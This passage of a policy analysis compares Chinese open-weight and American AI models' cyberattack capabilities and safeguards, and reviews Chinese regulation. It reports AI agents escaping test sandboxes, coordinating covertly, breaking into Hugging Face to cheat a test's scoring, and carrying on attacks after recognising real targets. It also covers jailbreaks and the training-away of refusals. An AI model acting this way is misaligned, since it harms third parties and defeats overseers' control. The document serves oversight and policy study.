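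Two of the underlying tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, measure hacking. ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the share of flags it captures. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, models rewrite a program in another programming language. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

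| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matches the American models on exam questions but does much worse on long tasks. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

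CAISI tested these American models with their developers' filters switched off, to see the most they could do. A criminal with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account would get less capability than CAISI measured, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets all the capability shown in the GLM column.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed a month later. CAISI tested it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so differences of a few points on this test mean little. Kimi K3 did not manage to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

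The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and they estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Real networks are often harder to attack than this one, which has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a route that its designers built in.

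### How far behind they are at hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimated how many months open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from problems that a data analyst might solve to ones that require ten years' security experience. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute based its headline estimate of four to seven months on these two results. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

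The institute trusts the network result less, partly because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The test also doesn't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep following a long plan. The real gap may be slightly shorter than the estimate, since the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

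They also warned against using the figures to judge other capabilities. A four-month lag in hacking doesn't imply a four-month lag in biology. They wrote that the result also didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leap in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

One Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, apparently matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within about four months. Z.ai launched it in August, after a two-week delay for safety testing. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They attributed this finding to an unnamed American developer, but it matches one that Anthropic's researchers published in September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano,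 Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two models directly.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On an internal Anthropic test of taking control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Those successes are too few to rank the two models, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash succeeded in none.

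Anthropic's staff also worked with the model by hand. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two Chrome flaws that were already public. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of running time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

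Anthropic sells competing models and was preparing to go public, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, so its account deserves some suspicion, but other testers found much the same. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the two assessments agree.

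The House committees concluded that nobody could assume any longer that Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But GLM-5.2 was already only about four months behind on CAISI's measure, and the gap had hardly changed. By August, the best American model from four months earlier was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

GLM-5.3 remains well behind the newest American models at cyberattacks. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, who reported the figures before Anthropic's tests, noted that nobody had verified them independently. Z.ai states in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", and that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, with every gain coming from further training. If so, Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploitation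 scores in about two months without building a new base model, and other developers who start from published weights may be able to make similar gains.

In October, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

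Memorisation may have inflated some of these scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original program can spot what someone has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation probably affects absolute scores more than the comparison between countries.

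### What the models refuse

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and the model refused most of them. Well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) didn't help much and often made the answers less detailed. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench without stating a criminal purpose, so its refusals protect mainly against criminals who reveal their intentions.

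Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint assessment, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own models in that comparison, and could have trained them against techniques its staff already knew.

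CAISI asked the models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct, so a detailed wrong answer would score as badly for safety as a useful one.

These results describe the models as their developers released them. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away, which the House committees estimate takes a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI therefore treats its findings as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. Anthropic's altered version of GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work. The altered Flash version refused 14%.

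Tom's Hardware noted that people already share many such altered models on Hugging Face, often for security testing. It also noted that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. Most lone criminals therefore couldn't run the full model that fast unless they rented the machines. The smaller Flash version needs less computing power, and it built the $20 exploit.

### Why a published model cannot be withdrawn

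Monitoring, account bans and withdrawal all depend on requests passing through computers that the developer or a licensed host controls. Requests to a private copy of the weights never reach the developer, so it can't filter them or ban the user. Deleting the weights from its website doesn't remove the copies people have already made. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in June, the directive could have shut down the official service, but anyone with a copy could have kept using the model.

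A developer gives up much of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The company first restricted the model's most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. It then published the weights and acknowledged on X that it couldn't control how people would use or modify them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

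Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company rather than downloading the models themselves. The host can monitor and ban customers just as OpenAI can, but its bans are weaker because a banned customer can switch to another host or run the model on their own computer.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean financial companies. Seven had reported leaks by 5 October, including three of the country's largest banks, and The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) put the number of people affected at more than 67,000. About 25,000 were Shinhan Bank customers. Yegaram Savings Bank reported another 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026).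 The data included names, incomes, loan limits and national registration numbers. The financial regulator saw no sign that thieves could use the data directly to make payments, but warned of scam calls.

The American security company CrowdStrike identified the attacker's tools from files left in open folders on the servers. The main one was ARTEX, a Chinese open-source program that searches networks for weaknesses and plans ways in. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to ones from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that in this case ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and that GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model, did some further work through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The attacker also asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data.

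CrowdStrike believes with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. As of early October, the Korean authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, thought it highly likely that AI did, since people working by hand would have needed weeks or months to reach so many companies. In The Korea Times' *\[EXPLAINER\] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), he also cautioned against blaming China because of a Chinese tool, since anyone can download it.

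The House committees presented the breaches as an early warning about Chinese models, but the attacker used V4.1-Flash, the DeepSeek model that built no exploits in Anthropic's tests. The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and went for easier targets, such as a loan-inquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for employees, and probably tried passwords that others had already stolen. A cheap model was good enough for that, and price may have mattered more than skill. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

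The attacker probably didn't run DeepSeek's weights privately either. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) says the requests likely went through a reseller. The reseller might have noticed them if it had been looking. The breaches are therefore better evidence about cheap, poorly supervised services than about downloadable weights.

### Attacks with closed American models

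Criminals and spies have used American models for similar work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group that it called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* describes it as the first reported AI-orchestrated cyberattack. The group could have used a Chinese model without an American company watching, but it chose Claude. This may be because open-weight models were then six to ten months behind at hacking, by UK AISI's measurements. Less well-funded users continued to misuse Claude in 2026, including the two apparent undergraduates who attacked about fifty organisations.

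The published cases probably understate the misuse of open-weight models relative to closed ones, so counting them can't show which kind does more harm. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse, but when a criminal runs a model on his own computer, nobody else has a record, and investigators learn about it only if he makes a mistake like the one in Korea.

Criminals can still get a lot of help from American models despite their safeguards. The hacking group GTG-1002, for example, got Claude to do much of its work before Anthropic stopped it. In 2025, the group would have lost some capability by switching to an unmonitored Chinese model. Since the release of GLM-5.3, it would lose less, and Anthropic could no longer cut off its access.

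### What defenders gain from open models

Z.ai responds to these worries by arguing that defenders need open models too. In a public list cited by eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company says its GLM models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rates more than 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

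Some defenders have few alternatives to the Chinese models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who says that some closed developers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

Developers can also help defenders without publishing a model's weights. Anthropic gave partners restricted access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, several times Z.ai's total. Both counts come from companies with products to promote, and neither shows how many flaws were fixed. Still, restricted access seems to deliver much of the benefit, at least to the organisations that the company picks. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project is unlikely to be picked, so a Chinese model may be the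 best one available to them.

GLM-5.3 is better suited to defence than to attack, by Z.ai's own scores. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws, slightly more than Mythos 5, but it was far behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. A defender can repair a flaw without building an attack. But Z.ai also reports in its model card that the gains over GLM-5.2 were largest in the later stages of exploitation, so this advantage may be temporary. Defenders also take time to install fixes. The $20 exploit used flaws that were already public, so it threatens people who haven't updated their browsers, and cheaper exploits make each week of delay more dangerous.

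### What this implies for harm per use

Switching to a Chinese model seems to add modest risk for ordinary users. A company such as DoorDash has no interest in using a model to hack banks, and its main worry is that an outsider will hijack its AI agents through a malicious email or document. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but less well than the American ones. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly broke explicit instructions in Irregular's tests, which matters to a company that gives it access to customer data.

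Harm per use is probably considerably higher for criminals who move, because safeguards limit how much of a model's capability they can use. They can use nearly all of GLM-5.3's hacking ability but only part of Fable 5's, so *c* is likely to exceed both *a* and *b* even though the American model is stronger. The difference is smallest for crude attacks like those in Korea, which a weak model can support, and largest for attacks on well-defended software.

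This lowers the amount of leakage that would cancel out the benefit of the American review. Developers such as Anthropic already had safeguards against hacking before the review existed, so the review may reduce harm per use only slightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it cuts harm per use from 3 to 2, and that the same criminals would do 10 per use with a Chinese model. The break-even leakage rate is then (3 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 12.5%. But the earlier safeguards also mean that leakage is probably small. Criminals put off by refusals already had reason to leave when the companies introduced them, and only those who leave because of the review count as leakage.

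The biological evidence supports a weaker conclusion. GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions that American models decline, and it does nearly as well as they do on general science exams. So *c* is probably higher than *b*, but these tests don't show that its answers would help someone make a pathogen. Nobody has published an estimate of the lag in biology like UK AISI's for hacking. Even a small increase in the probability would matter, because the possible damage is so large.

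The June order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the review gives someone planning a biological attack little reason to switch models. That would change if the government added biology to the benchmark and developers responded by refusing more questions, because the people they refused could still ask GLM-5.2.

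## What China's own rules already require

Chinese developers work under binding rules at home, so a model that the American review doesn't cover may still have passed another government's checks. How much those checks protect a bank in Seoul or a hospital in Ohio depends on when they apply and what officials look for.

### The 2023 Interim Measures

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which several Chinese ministries issued in July 2023. They apply to companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public within China. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, explains that research and internal use fall outside them. A company that launches a chatbot in China has duties at three stages:

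1. During training, it has to follow rules on the data it uses and on annotation, the labels that people attach to that data. Regulators can inspect both the data and the algorithms.
2. Before launch, it has to file its algorithm with the government and apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for a security assessment if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities".
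3. After launch, it has to control what the service produces, protect users and label AI-generated content.

A draft from April 2023 would have required the assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text requires it only for services that could sway or organise public opinion, which presumably include any popular chatbot.

The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the rules apply to a company once it provides a service to the public in mainland China, and that regulators can then look back at how it trained the underlying model. A laboratory that trained a model but never offered it to the Chinese public would apparently have none of these duties.

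For companies that do come under the rules, the process can be slow. According to Abiri, Baidu held its chatbot back for about six months during its assessment, six times the maximum length of the American review. Unlike an American developer, Baidu also could not decline to be assessed.

### Weights downloaded abroad

A German company that downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it for customers in Frankfurt isn't serving the Chinese public, so the Interim Measures place no duties on it. They may not cover Z.ai's release of the weights either. Zhao says that publishing weights "may not clearly count as providing a service to the public". As worded, the Measures also don't seem to cover a Chinese company that sells access only to foreign customers.

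Foreign users may still benefit indirectly. If a developer serves Chinese and foreign customers with the same model, an inspection of its training data affects both groups. But a copy of the model's weights doesn't include the filters on a Chinese chatbot. Zhao says managing the risk then requires safeguards in each product that uses a copy.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The Chinese rules were mainly a response to what chatbots might say. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, write that China has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". Their example is a safety benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry. The benchmark's "content safety" category covers "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies.

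American evaluators focus on hacking and, in CAISI's case, biology. A model could pass a Chinese assessment by handling questions about Taiwan the way officials want and still help someone attack a browser.

This fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 would attempt exploits when the testers stated no criminal purpose. Z.ai may filter its own Chinese service more strictly, but foreigners who download the weights get the behaviour CAISI saw.

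*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that China could easily adapt its pre-launch system to restrict models for safety reasons. The legal part looks easy, since companies already submit to assessments and regulators can inspect their training data. The testing would be harder to add, because checking a chatbot's political answers takes different skills from testing whether it can attack a simulated company network.

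### Framework 3.0

Chinese officials have begun to identify AI dangers unrelated to political content. In September 2026, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Zhao, the dangers it lists include models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers validate safety during training, before the near-final stage preferred for the American review.

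However, the framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. It gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to watch a model during training. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed something close to that, in which an outside evaluator would have the same level of access as an employee and checkpoints would take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. Zhao points out that American regulation does not require this either.

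Other Chinese documents are also voluntary. In July, TC260 published a guide to deploying AI agents safely, and in September it opened a consultation on developing them. The internet regulator warned on 1 September about frontier models getting around sandboxes, the closed environments that restrict what a system can reach. In early November, an official at China's top economic planning agency said the country meant to build security measures into the development process, which suggests binding rules may follow.

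### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 in August is the clearest case of a Chinese developer holding back a model because of its dangers. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Z.ai also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. This resembles the American plan to give defenders a head start, but the American head start is at least twice as long.

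*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary measures with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests. The reports of the delay don't list what the partners tested or name a result that would have stopped the release. They also don't mention any test of biological knowledge or of whether the model deceives evaluators. Framework 3.0 named that kind of deception as a danger a month later.

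The delay also had a large gap, because Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash before the two weeks were over, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. In Anthropic's tests, Flash built a working browser exploit for about $20.

Defenders may have used the two weeks to fix some of the flaws Z.ai reported to them. Anthropic's later tests of the full model showed that it still lacked strong safeguards.

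### Reports that Beijing would limit open release

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which covered both closed and open models, and two of the article's unnamed sources said any limits might apply only to future models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* noted that the government already had the power to stop open releases and had not used it, which suggested that officials didn't yet consider them dangerous enough to stop.

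Ten days after the report, Xi Jinping gave a speech that called for encouraging open source and, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers concluded from the call for open source that the matter was settled, but Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Companies could not export the prohibited ones at all and would need a licence for the restricted ones. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the entries that matter most here:

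- The draft prohibits the export of AI technology for generating malicious code, above certain thresholds, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.
- It restricts AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities that meets specified benchmarks.
- It restricts the weights, source code and architecture of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), or ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

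The ministry said it wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It also named attacks on infrastructure by non-state groups as a danger. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that the entry on frontier models mainly protects intellectual property and that the cyber entries mainly protect the Chinese state. Whatever their purpose, the rules would make people abroad safer if they kept dangerous weights in China. None of the AI entries that Akin describes concerns biological weapons, but a separate part of the draft prohibits exporting techniques for making pathogens more dangerous.

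The numerical thresholds miss some of the models that matter most. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the draft's compute threshold. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, so on these estimates no released Chinese model reaches it either. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed two trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 has only 753 billion, although it is better at hacking than Kimi K3. The draft would cover a similar model only because of its ranking or its cyber capabilities.

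The draft is also lenient towards open release. It exempts AI technology that is already public, so the controls don't cover GLM-5.3 itself. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The ministry promises automatic licences for restricted technology that a company wants to make open-source. It describes this process as export on filing, as quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua.

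Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model that stays on servers in China, because the draft doesn't count remote access as an export. Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would count as one.

One part took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm JT&N, gives licensing model weights as an example of what companies must register, but stresses that registration is not a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state-media account relayed by etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). If that account is accurate, registration gave the government information about the releases and hardly delayed them.

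Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. At that point, China had adopted a registration requirement but no general limit on publishing model weights.

### What developers changed after the draft

Some developers had nonetheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, though it is "not perfect".

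This is probably more useful than refusals for open-weight models, because teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than training it to stop refusing. The reports describe what the companies did but don't include independent tests of how much hacking ability remains.

Alibaba went further and released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. But it had already kept its top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, which weakens the evidence that the government influenced this decision.

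### Whether China regulates more than the United States

There is a good case that China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Its rules for AI services offered to the public are binding, while the American federal review is voluntary. Chinese regulators can require an assessment before launch and inspect training data, whereas the American state laws require no government testing. Chinese developers have also had to register certain exports of advanced AI since October. An American politician would be wrong to describe Chinese companies as unregulated at home.

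Foreign users benefit much less from these rules, because the Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China and the guidance on deception and loss of control is optional. Chinese companies were also still publishing model weights in October.

The protection of foreign users is what matters for estimating leakage. Almost nothing that Chinese regulators can enforce applies to a South Korean or American criminal who switches from Claude to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. The harm he can do with that copy (*c* in the formula) is therefore about as high as the capability tests suggest, even though China heavily regulates the model's developer.

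China's export controls could lower the risk from foreign attackers. If officials refused licences for the most dangerous model weights, attackers abroad would have to use weaker downloadable models or accounts that a Chinese company could monitor and close. The promise of automatic licences makes such refusals unlikely under the present draft. But Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, and it could do so without any agreement with Washington.

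## Dangers that arise inside American laboratories

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. American law applies to all three companies, so American rules could reduce this kind of harm whatever China does. The August review is badly suited to reducing it, because the review comes after most of the training and testing in which such accidents happen.

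### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion.

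OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when the company was training research models it did not plan to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, in closed environments that should have kept most of them off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. When heavy agent activity brought the service down on 4 July, the managers handling the outage did not know about the messages. They rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

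By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July. That same day, agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had entered other companies' systems too.

OpenAI invited two researchers from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

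Most of these agents had tasks they couldn't solve. The test contained 898 hacking tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. The agents were wrong about the scoring, and the attack gained them nothing. Of the agents that recognised they were attacking a real company, some refused to take part and others carried on.

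### Anthropic, Meta and a government tester

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began on 23 July and found three break-ins by the next day. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

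| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Had tried to abort the task and couldn't |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
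| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour. It later withdrew some of its claims about what the models had believed. When it edited the Mythos 5 record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Closing the internet connection would therefore have prevented the damage without removing the tendency that caused it.

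Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which its AI left a test environment and hacked another company, according to Digital Trends' *AI models keep escaping their sandboxes*. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that, as in the earlier case, Irregular was the testing partner and the environment was badly configured.

Government testers also had trouble. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

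The known damage from these incidents was small. The attacker who used cheap AI tools against South Korean financial companies that autumn affected far more people. If the incidents described here justify new rules, it is mostly because more capable models could do more harm in the same position. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

### Why a review before release misses these accidents

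The model that led the attack on Hugging Face would not have gone to officials for the framework's 30-day review, because OpenAI had built it for internal research. Anthropic's incidents happened during the company's pre-release tests, and one incident involved an early model version that officials would not normally have seen.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names it as a participant, and OpenAI had begun giving it to selected partners in June. If the framework had existed then, officials could have tested the model before the attack. But a high score on the American hacking benchmark wouldn't have shown that copies of the model would join an attack on a company that had nothing to do with their task. Anthropic does audit for dangerous tendencies before release, but it admits that this auditing "did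 not warn us" of misbehaviour so severe.

More government review also means more tests of the kind that went wrong. CAISI often receives versions with reduced safeguards, and UK AISI had its own incident while testing such a version of Mythos 5. The framework's high-security environments may reduce the risk, but outsiders don't know what they involve.

Some of the most capable models may also do a lot of work inside a company before release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October 2026. After an 11-week investigation, METR concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at its earlier rate, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Agents that help build the next model may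 need access to internal systems that Anthropic kept separate from its hacking tests. Delaying a model's public release does little to reduce this danger, although the framework would limit employees' access to the model while officials had it.

### Rules that would reach the laboratory

Containment standards would probably have made the most difference. After its incidents, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules, which resemble what a regulator might require:

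- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every test.
- Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close human supervision and reports any way out that it finds.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other routes.
- The instructions state which systems the model may and may not touch.
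- A monitor watches throughout, and if the model goes beyond those limits, it alerts a person and ends the test.

Anthropic believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four of its incidents. OpenAI's case was harder to prevent, because the company had tested its environment and the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time. Monitoring might still have stopped them. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

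That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Anthropic found that its own new monitor, which reviews records after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor relied on those statements. Anthropic's live monitors did catch the behaviour, so a standard would have to do more than require a monitor.

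A duty to report incidents might have brought outside attention to OpenAI's problem in late May, about six weeks before the attack. It would also have warned other developers. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's announcement, when its own January incident was about six months old.

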